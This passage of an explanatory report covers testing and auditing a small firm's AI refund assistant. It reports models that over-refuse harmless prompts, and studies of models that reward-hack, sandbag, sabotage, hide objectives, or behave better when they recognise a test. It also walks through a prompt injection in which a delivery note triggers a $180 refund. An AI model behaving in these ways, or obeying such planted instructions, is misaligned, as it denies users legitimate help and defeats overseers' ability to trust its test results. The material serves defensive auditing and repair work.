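Outside testers bring experience that a small firm cannot build by itself. The refund firm's engineers have seen one refund assistant fail. A tester who has worked on twenty may know that they often fail when a customer changes an order halfway through a return, and can try that on the first morning. Outsiders also lack the builders' assumptions about how people will use the product. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at leading AI laboratories in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The survey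 records opinions about very capable models, so it is weak evidence of what a week of testing does for a small firm's product.

The incentives also change if the client wants to know whether its product is safe. A firm about to connect its assistant to a bank account may choose the tester with the toughest reputation, give it access to the whole product and ask to hear about any problems. The argument that testing produces only paperwork applies mainly to tests a firm buys to show someone else.

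### Singapore's pilot

The most useful evidence on small-scale outside testing comes from Singapore. Between February and May 2025, AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or intended for use, the tester had to come from outside the organisation, and the work had to be technical testing of the whole application rather than a review of procedures.

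These rules excluded the purest form of paperwork, in which an assessor only checks that a testing policy exists. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf test sets, except to look for unsafe content in public-facing applications. Most often they built tests for the particular application, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual situations. These custom tests support the claim that outsiders can adapt to a client's product, at least when the client helps plan the test. Participants found it difficult to decide what to test, and human experts were critical at every stage.

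The pilot is much weaker evidence that testing makes products safer. Its main aim was to record good testing practice. The participants volunteered, and the pilot did not compare their applications with similar ones that had no tester. Twelve of the 17 applications served the organisations' own staff, and most kept a person in the loop, so few resembled an assistant that pays refunds to the public on its own.

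Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* comes closer to showing an effect. It covers a report on assessments in public administration, public safety and legal services, some of them connected with the pilot. The assessments reportedly led to clearer decisions about deployment and identified specific improvements the systems needed beforehand. If so, they produced more than paperwork. But Resaro sells AI testing, and identifying improvements doesn't mean that anyone made them.

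The programme that followed the pilot makes independent checking harder. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), only the client and the tester see the results unless they agree to share them. Participants publish limited details of the application, the risks they considered and the testing methods. Regulators may observe unless a participant declines to involve them. Publishing the methods helps others copy good ones. Confidentiality probably attracts firms that would otherwise refuse an outside test, but it also lets a participant advertise that it took part without revealing that it failed.

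Testers also benefit, because the foundation introduces them to potential customers. It warns clients that a tester who works for free the first time may use the programme to win paid work later. This is a normal way to build a market, and it gives clients cheap access to expertise, but a tester who hopes the client will pay for later work has the same incentive that caused trouble in Gujarat.

### Remedies and the incentives they change

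Accreditation is arriving first, giving clients a way to screen testers and giving testers a status they would not want to lose. AI Verify Foundation planned to open a scheme by the third quarter of 2026. Its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes the scheme as free, lasting 12 months at a time, and assessing a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST, an international non-profit for the cybersecurity industry, launched a similar accreditation in August 2026. CREST's standard covers the whole application, including its data sources, memory and tools, and requires applicants to hold or seek CREST's accreditation for ordinary security testing.

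Either badge should help the refund firm avoid a tester who knows nothing about prompt injection, but neither guarantees that a capable tester will work hard on a particular job. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and the same firms reported more honestly once they were paid and checked differently. Both schemes' announced criteria cover a tester's competence, methods and records. An accrediting body would change incentives much more if it also repeated a sample of each accredited firm's tests and removed firms that had clearly skipped the work.

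AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in Singapore's pilot also wanted standards and accreditation to help two testers reach the same result on the same system. That consistency is realistic for fixed tests, though judges would have to become more reliable first. It could backfire for open-ended red-teaming, because the easiest way for two testers to agree is to run the same list of attacks.

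Disclosing the scope and the tester's access makes it harder for a client to benefit from a narrow test. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions could serve as a template. It covers which version of the system the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, how much time and access the testers had, who was on the team and how the fixes will be checked. The retail chain could ask for one page of answers with every report, sent directly by the tester. The chain could then at least see whether the refund firm had left out the delivery notes.

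To stop a developer from burying bad results, the chain could also ask it to name its tester before the test begins and to promise to share the report whatever it contains. This costs almost nothing. But somebody at the chain has to understand the answers, and a buyer without expertise may only check that every box is filled in.

Repeat testing gives the tester a reason to do the work. Cutting corners pays when

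```
saving  >  P(someone repeats the test) × P(the repeat exposes the shortcut) × penalty
```

Suppose a tester can save $4,000 by skimping. If clients have one test in five repeated, as in Gujarat, and a repeat exposes a shallow test half the time, the tester faces a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty then has to exceed $40,000 for skimping to lose the tester money on average. Losing one small client would not cost that much, but losing an accreditation might, so repeat tests and accreditation work better together than separately.

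A small firm can run a cheaper check itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. The refund firm could plant a weakness in the test copy of its assistant, for example by letting it accept any order number that ends in 77. A tester who never reports it may have missed real weaknesses too. The firm doesn't need a safety specialist to do this, but one planted weakness is a small sample, and an obvious one would prove very little.

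The contract should also include a second test after the firm fixes the failures. AI Verify Foundation warns that an assessment by an accredited tester does not cover later changes to the system, and fixes are such changes. If the firm pays for the second test in advance, it will be less tempted to skip it, and the tester will have to check that the old attacks no longer work.

Assigning testers independently removes their reason to please the client, because the client did not choose them. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that who pays affects credit ratings. Researchers compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Yet in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.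 Under Illinois's new audit law, large AI developers hire their own auditors.

Small developers could still try a version of the Gujarat system. A trade association could collect a fee from each member, pay testers a fixed rate and assign them at random from a list of qualified firms. The rate would have to cover a proper test, since otherwise testers would skimp no matter who paid them. Random assignment might also send a specialist in medical chatbots to test a refund assistant. With so few specialists available, the association might have to choose at random among only two or three. A retail chain with enough bargaining power could more simply choose the tester itself and deduct the fee from what it pays the developer.

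An insurer that covers wrong refunds loses money when a tester misses a serious flaw, so it has a reason to choose careful testers and check their work. But it may prefer cheaper protection, such as a low limit on claims or an exclusion for prompt injection, and then the quality of the test matters much less to it. The refund firm should also find out who pays the claims. A company that both publishes a standard and arranges insurance, as the one behind AIUC-1 does, gains from certifying more products. Its incentive to reject bad ones depends on how much of each claim it has to pay itself.

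## Which failures do these tests miss?

Even a careful tester with no reason to please the client can miss a serious failure if the contract covers only attacks. Almost every test a small developer can download or buy checks only whether an attacker can make the system misbehave. Garak mostly sends jailbreaks and injections, hosted scanners advertise how many kinds of attack they run, and contests pay people for breaking in. Few of these tests would reveal whether the model pursues unintended goals when nobody is attacking it.

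Suppose the refund firm fine-tuned its assistant on old support conversations from a time when managers rewarded staff for closing complaints cheaply. Staff often steered customers who were owed a refund towards store credit, and the assistant now does the same. The customers are honest, the replies are polite, and no money goes to the wrong person. Testing with more hostile delivery notes would not expose the habit. A database check for refunds that broke the rules would also miss it, because no refund was issued.

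Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls a systematic search for such tendencies an alignment audit. The tendencies include hidden goals and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Some attack software also covers some of these tendencies. Wei and colleagues' search, for example, had categories for deceptive behaviour and deliberate underperformance. But a firm that buys an ordinary scan should assume it has learned very little about anything other than attacks.

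### Auditing games

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's unintended tendencies, so an auditor who finds three cannot know how many remain. An auditing game avoids this problem. One group trains a model to have a particular hidden objective, and people who do not know the objective try to find it.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind with four teams. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another 2025 game, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

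Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play the reward-hacking game repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. It found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

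If the runs were independent, at least one of any four would be correct about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87^4). Pooling many runs did no better, which suggests that the agents tended to make the same mistakes or that the pooling step discarded some correct answers. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent's score may be too high.

Anthropic tested two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

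### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One game with one model is weak evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

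The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a batch of replies whose openings the tool had written | 51.6% |
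| Chat, plus a batch of messages the target wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a batch of plain texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus adjustments to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts at once. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could give the target plain text to continue, it never did. The honesty adjustment made results worse because the adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then wasted time on them.

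Success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The refund assistant also learned from conversations, which may make a habit harder to find. But nobody trained it to deny anything, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary chat reliably exposed behaviours that appear in everyday replies, such as flattery. The store-credit habit would probably be easy to spot too, once somebody tested a conversation in which a customer was owed cash.

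### How Petri runs an audit

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, can hold those conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the process, which has four steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain words of a situation and what to explore.
2. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It invents a user, writes the target's standing instructions and supplies made-up results when the target uses a tool.
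3. The auditor and the target exchange messages. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript, scores it for many kinds of behaviour and cites the messages behind each score.

The refund firm could write a seed in which a customer returns a faulty kettle within the allowed period and doesn't know they can ask for cash. The auditor would play the customer, and the firm would add a rule for scoring whether the assistant mentioned the refund.

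Anthropic ran the first version on 14 leading models with 111 seeds and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. It also found models reporting their fictional employers for wrongdoing, sometimes over harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects the models were partly playing along with a story. A worrying score may therefore reflect the scenario more than how the model would behave at work.

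Petri has changed since then. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. In May, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that users would see the results as neutral. Version 3.0 came out at the same time, and version 3.0.9 was out by late May.

A small team needs an engineer who can install a Python package and run a command, plus accounts with the companies that provide the auditor and judge models. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 kinds of behaviour to score. A full run takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount, so the documentation recommends starting with about five scenarios. It also warns that model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. A firm whose product depends on an account with one provider should check that provider's rules before testing,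 or use a separate provider for the tests.

Using cheap models for an audit can make its results less useful. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results, and a weak judge can produce enough noise to hide real differences between targets. *Running Audits* also recommends comparing runs rather than relying on absolute scores. The refund firm is well placed to do this because it still has the original open-weight model. If it runs the same seeds on that model and its fine-tuned version, using the same scoring rules, the difference will show roughly what the fine-tuning changed.

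### What Petri leaves to people

Petri's users have to supply the ideas for test scenarios. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on a seed written by a person. The ready-made seeds are little help to a shop, since Sheshadri and colleagues describe them as mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. When their agent could read Petri's transcripts from those seeds, its success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%, because it relied on the transcripts instead of exploring on its own.

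People also have to read the results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. Of the five models they prepared, three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, and a researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

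The researcher classified all five correctly, but Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but Petri left those findings out when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. He found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

A small firm can copy that method by sorting the transcripts by score and reading the worst 20 or 30, rather than looking only at the averages. But it won't have a reader as experienced as the researcher, Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. For subtler sabotage, *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that people still have to read transcripts, even after several rounds of checking by AI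 agents.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri is for exploring what a model might do. Once a firm suspects a particular behaviour, Anthropic's other open tool, Bloom, measures how often it occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages. A model studies the user's description of the behaviour, and then invents scenarios that might bring it out. Next, an agent plays out each scenario with the target, simulating the user and any tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom calculates

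```
elicitation rate = conversations that score 7 or more / all conversations
```

To validate Bloom, the team instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show about as often as the instructed one. The best judge model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86, but this comparison used only 40 transcripts, and the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

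The choice of model for playing out the scenarios can greatly change the result. For one of the ten behaviours, growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six points when other models did. A low rate can therefore mean that the simulated user was unconvincing. Meridian Labs tells users of *Petri Bloom*, the current version, to publish the full configuration with any result, and a customer who receives a Bloom score should ask for it.

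### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens a clean result because the model may behave better in the test than it does with real customers. In the worst case, a model misbehaves in a share *f* of real conversations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

```
measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f
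```

If a model had a real failure rate of 5% but recognised 80% of its tests and behaved safely in those, the measured rate would be 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Real models are less consistent than this, and some recognise a test without changing their behaviour. A clean report doesn't show whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

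Developers have reported the problem in their own results. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri in 2025, it concluded that evaluation awareness had probably made a few scores, such as the one for self-preservation, look slightly too good. The scenarios contained plenty of clues that they were tests. Some messages were dated 2024, before the target's training data ended. The simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real people do, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

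Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a score called the realism win rate to measure how easily Petri's transcripts could be distinguished from real use. The score averaged 4.6% in tests for reward hacking, and rose to 32.8% when the auditor had the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the artificial setting had apparently not hidden much reward hacking in this case. The setting might matter more for behaviour that a model has stronger reasons to avoid in a test.

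*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a later project that had a model criticise and revise the auditor's messages and ran the target inside real software for coding agents. Together, these techniques tripled the realism win rate, and targets remarked much less often that they might be in a test. Anthropic supplied most of the computing for the experiments, which included its own models. The drop in remarks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

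In one transcript from the sabotage study, a saboteur model refused an urgent, unauthorised request, as a safe model should. A tester who saw only the reply would have recorded a pass, but in its written reasoning the model had considered whether the request was a test and what it would gain by passing.

The refund assistant may never reason about tests, but it could respond differently to invented orders if they look nothing like real ones. An order from "Test Customer 1" for a single item costing exactly $100 is a poor substitute for a real order with three items, a discount code and an earlier complaint. The firm should base its test orders on real ones, with the personal details changed. It should also test the assistant inside the finished product. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* does this automatically, but mainly for coding agents, so the firm's engineer would have to write the code to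 connect it to the refund system.

### The limits of black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to see what behavior emerges. Documents about its training and use help them decide where to look for problems.

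The auditing games give this argument mixed support. Black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models, and Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its agent's success in the reward-hacking game. But across the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, the best tools were black-box. The five tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on those with stronger training against confessing. Access to a model's internals helps only an auditor who can interpret them, which the agent often could not do.

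Those black-box tools also need more control over the target than many customers have. Each depends on writing part of the target's reply, having the target write the user's message, or removing the chat format. Meridian Labs notes that many leading providers restrict or forbid writing part of the reply. A customer of a hosted model may have only ordinary chat, which has a lower success rate. Some providers also hide part of the model's reasoning, so the customer would never see evidence like that in the saboteur's transcript.

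The refund firm runs its own model and can use all three techniques. Its most useful extra access may be to the training data, which an engineer can search without knowing interpretability. An engineer who spent a morning searching the old conversations for "store credit" could find the habit faster than any audit of the finished model would.

### Expert knowledge and later changes

Some failures in a transcript are obvious only to an expert. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the shop owes nothing for a faulty washing machine because the 30-day return window has closed. The reply follows the shop's policy, so an automated judge and the firm's engineer might both approve it, but a consumer lawyer could recognise that the law gives the customer a longer period.

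Neither tool solves this problem. Anthropic warns that Petri's auditor may not be able to handle scenarios that require specialist knowledge. Gupta and colleagues found that some of the serious disagreements they examined between Bloom's judge and a person involved highly technical transcripts. The firm could pay a lawyer to spend two hours reading conversations about faulty goods, which would cost much less than a general test and might find more.

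Other failures arise only after launch, and a pre-launch test can catch them only if the tester imagined the circumstances that cause them. The shop may start selling medicines, a delivery company may change the format of its notes, or customers may start asking the assistant questions nobody expected. The provider may also update the model, which can cause new failures.

The setting can matter as much as the timing. The models that Treutlein and colleagues trained to sabotage work misbehaved mainly in Anthropic's own work, so an audit that left out those tasks could easily have passed them. Harmless products can have the same weakness on a smaller scale. An assistant might treat customers fairly for most of the year but become evasive during the January sales, when the queue is long and it has instructions to keep conversations short.

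### Which gaps matter to which firm

For a firm that builds on a hosted model, most of the risk of unintended aims comes from the provider's training, which the firm can't inspect or fix. It can read the provider's published audits. Anthropic, for example, has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But in these audits the provider is assessing its own product, and they don't cover the firm's own instructions to the assistant. The firm can do more about those instructions. If they tell the assistant to keep refunds low, it may discourage valid claims even without a hidden objective. The firm should therefore prioritize testing realistic conversations with honest customers, getting an expert's view of the riskiest subjects, and retesting whenever the provider changes the model.

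A firm that trains its own model from scratch faces all of these gaps. Nobody else has audited the model, its training may have rewarded something unintended, and it has no earlier version for comparison. Such a firm has the strongest reason to pay for an alignment audit and to give the auditors its weights, training data and records.

The original developer may have audited the open-weight model, but the refund firm is responsible for any habit the model picked up from the old support conversations. The firm can start by testing both the original model and the fine-tuned one on 30 conversations in which an honest customer is owed cash. If the original model mentions the refund in 28 and the fine-tuned model in only 11, the firm has found a failure that a jailbreak scan would not have reported.

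## Can a team without safety staff fix what the tests find?

A team without safety staff can usually stop a hidden instruction from triggering a payment, because the most reliable fix is ordinary code in the payment system. Changing the model's behavior is harder and can break something else.

Suppose the refund firm's tester reports one serious finding. The tester put a hidden instruction in the delivery note of a test order, then asked the assistant when the order would arrive. The assistant answered and also issued a $180 refund.

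### From the report to a repair

The engineer should first repeat the attack to see how often it works. If the note triggers a refund in 14 of 20 tries, the attack already fails 30% of the time without a repair, so one failed try after a change would be weak evidence that the change worked. Until the repair is ready, the assistant can propose refunds for a person to approve.

Next, the engineer traces how the text led to a payment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends looking for a source (a way for an attacker to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Here the source is the delivery note and the sink is the refund tool. The assistant looked up the order, received the whole record, including the note, and called the refund tool, which paid without any checks. The firm could keep the note away from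 the model, get the model to ignore it, or make the refund tool block the refund.

The easiest option is to keep the note from the assistant. The assistant doesn't need courier instructions to decide on a refund, so the engineer can drop that field from the record in an hour or so. The assistant then won't be able to tell a customer whether the courier has the gate code, but the firm can probably accept that. Text from strangers still reaches the model through return reasons, emails and product names, so the firm also needs a repair that works wherever a malicious instruction is hidden.

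### Four kinds of fix

The times below are rough estimates for a product this small. The system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to the model.

| Fix | Skill | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the system prompt | Anyone who can edit the instructions | Hours | Strict wording makes the assistant refuse honest requests |
| Add a filter | An engineer who can run a small classifier and set its threshold | Days, plus a check on every record | False alarms block honest customers |
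| Retrain the model | An engineer who can fine-tune a model and build training data | Weeks, plus computing and a full retest | Needless refusals, poorer instruction-following, possible loss of other safety training |
| Limit what the assistant can do without approval | An engineer who knows the refund system | Days, plus staff time for approvals | Some honest customers wait |

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, compared all four kinds on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 injection tests. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

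| Defence | Kind | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Rewording | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | Rewording | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Progent | Limits on tools | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tools | 30% | 27% | 1% |

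Rewording barely reduced GPT-4o's usefulness, but more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. It is worth an afternoon's work as an extra layer, but *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on it. The paper's adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from system prompts and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself.

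Filters vary widely in how much legitimate work they block. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 of them on the records that agents read, including those in a simulated retail and airline customer service desk. At its default setting, one popular filter, ProtectAI v2, would have blocked 80% of the legitimate customer service tasks. PIGuard would have blocked 21%, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 none. PIGuard flagged a message confirming a password change.

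A good published score is little help in choosing a filter. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95% of injections in a public test set whose material it had partly trained on, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks. Horizon-Labs' filter, which had trained on similar text, did best on agents' records, catching 82% of AgentDojo's injections and all of those in the retail test. Liu advises developers to measure false alarms on their own product's records and count the tasks those alarms would block. An engineer at the refund firm can do this without attack expertise by running last month's orders through the filter. If each request involves five records, a 1% false alarm rate per record blocks about 5% of requests (1 − 0.99^5).

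The engineer should also make the filter remove only the suspicious note. In the AgentDyn tests, Prompt Guard 2 discarded the whole record whenever it detected an injection, even though the agent often needed the rest. Liu tested only static attacks and treats the detection rates as upper bounds. OpenAI reports that fully developed attacks, which resemble a scam more than a command, usually get past such filters.

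Li and colleagues tested retraining using Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. Attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 12% for ordinary Llama 3.3. It also completed 55% of tasks, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. That gain is too large to be explained by resistance to injections, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the training achieved. Li and colleagues still consider retraining more practical than the other approaches they tested.

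Limits on tools stopped nearly all the attacks but also most of the work. When *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to another set of tasks, usefulness similarly fell by 64% to 75% on three of four models. These systems have to work out which tools a task needs, and every AgentDyn task required the agent to change its plan partway through. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the benchmark leaves out human approval. Some of them developed DRIFT and PIGuard, so they have a stake in the results.

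The refund firm has an easier problem, because it has one dangerous tool and already knows the rules for using it. The refund tool can check the order database to confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the chat, that the warehouse has received the item, that the return is within the window, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. A refund that fails a check or exceeds a cap goes to a person. The $180 refund would have failed because nobody had returned anything. OpenAI makes the same argument using the example of a human support agent who can give refunds. A company expects customers to mislead its staff sometimes, so it sets fixed limits on the refunds staff can give.

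Two security companies report good results from taking the final decision away from the model under attack, though both have an interest in selling protection. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, a separate program with fixed rules checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) gave one agent the untrusted text and another the power to act. Of 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent, about two succeeded against the pair. Chance could hardly explain so large a drop, though some of the 649 might have failed on a second try anyway.

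The hidden note may also have influenced the assistant's summary, so the screen where a person approves refunds should show the order's details straight from the database. The cap also has to be high enough that staff see few requests, since someone who approves 200 a day will stop reading them.

### Why blocking the reported prompt leaves the weakness

The quickest repair is to block the sentence the tester used. The tester's attack will then fail, and the firm can mark the finding as closed. But the assistant still obeys instructions in delivery notes, so a fraudster can get around the block by rewording or translating the instruction.

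Training on the reported attack can fail for the same reason. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in Liu's retail test, but as short prompts rather than inside shop records. PIGuard caught 52% of the records containing those 53 instructions and 56% of the records containing the other nine.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a model whose gains on one prompt-injection test mostly did not carry over to two others. AI agents trained the model to score well on the first test, which closed 71% of the gap between its original score and a perfect one. The same training closed 2% of the gap on the second test and widened it by 12% on the third.

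The remedy is to hold back some attacks while making the repair. The refund firm could collect 60 attacks in six groups that differ in method, such as the language used, the field that contains the text or the authority the attacker claims. The engineer works with four groups, and a colleague keeps the other two. Splitting by group matters because a random split would put near-copies on both sides. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research on filters in which random splits gave higher scores than leaving out a whole dataset at a time.

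The firm also needs 100 honest requests, including some with odd but harmless notes. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Reported attack, 20 tries | 40 attacks the engineer used | 20 held-back attacks | 100 honest requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 succeed | 18 succeed | 9 succeed | 96 |
| Reported sentence blocked | 0 | 17 | 9 | 96 |
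| Stricter system prompt | 2 | 6 | 6 | 81 |
| Checks in the refund tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |

Blocking the sentence stops all the familiar attacks but none of the held-back ones. The stricter prompt cuts successful familiar attacks by two-thirds but held-back ones by only a third, and it gives 15 more honest customers a wrong answer. Even if none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 14%. But for the refund tool, the engineer can also read the code and work out which refunds it would allow, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

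If the engineer studies the failures on held-back attacks and adjusts the repair, those attacks are no longer a fair test and the colleague has to write new ones. An adaptive search, which changes its attacks in response to the defence, is a harder test. Many published defences have stopped stored attacks and then failed against adaptive ones.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

In 2024 Microsoft described how it repeated this kind of repair on Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), each round of its "break-fix" cycle had five stages:

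1. Staff assembled safety training data, some of it aimed at problems from the previous round.
2. They trained the model on this data mixed with ordinary examples.
3. They ran safety and quality benchmarks and chose the most promising versions.
4. A separate red team attacked those versions.
5. Staff used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round should address.

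Microsoft reported running "several rounds" but didn't give a number. On prompts from the red team, the finished models produced on average 75% less harmful content than the same models without the safety training. Some of the training data came from the red team's findings, so part of the improvement may be on problems the models were trained on.

The cycle took far more people than a small firm has. Microsoft had one team for the training and an independent red team to attack the trained models. The red team used PyRIT to automate many of the attacks, but its members checked and corrected the scores by hand and ran the more gradual multi-turn attacks themselves. For the later Phi-3.5 models, Microsoft recruited fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

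The finished models also refused too many harmless prompts. On XSTest, a public set of harmless and harmful prompts, Phi-3-mini refused 23% of the harmless ones and Phi-3-medium refused 12%. Meta's Llama 3 8B refused only 2% of the harmless prompts and slightly more of the harmful ones than Phi-3-medium, so a model can be cautious without refusing so many harmless requests. The cycle also left some weaknesses. Testers could still get the larger Phi-3.5 model to produce violent content and hate speech through role-play over several messages.

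A ten-person firm can follow the steps of the cycle in the same order, and keep some of its independence, by having one person make the repair and another write the held-back attacks.

### How fine-tuning can undo safety training

Microsoft fine-tuned its models to make them safer, but fine-tuning for another purpose can make models less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews studies in which models lost some of their safety training after fine-tuning on harmless examples from standard datasets. Researchers have suggested that safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or a small share of the model's parameters, and that a model may also drift back towards what it learned in its much larger original training.

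If the first few words matter most, support conversations could be risky to train on, because nearly all of them teach the model to open with an offer to help. The refund firm could plausibly have weakened its model this way, though this explanation would need testing on support data.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the harmless examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of harmful ones, which weakened the model's safety. It also cites evidence that training on a narrow task can cause misbehaviour well outside that task. Both this paper and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) came out in autumn 2026, so researchers are still working on the problem.

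The refund firm can measure how much fine-tuning weakened its own model's refusals by sending the same 200 harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned version. If the original refuses 190 and the fine-tuned version 150, training on the support conversations probably caused the drop. The firm could retrain with safety examples mixed in, as Microsoft did, or go back to the original model and put the returns policy in the system prompt. It should repeat the comparison after any retraining, including retraining meant to stop prompt injection.

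### What AI researchers can repair

Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could do the retraining. They chose ten failures, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, deception and the disclosure of private information. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on an open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

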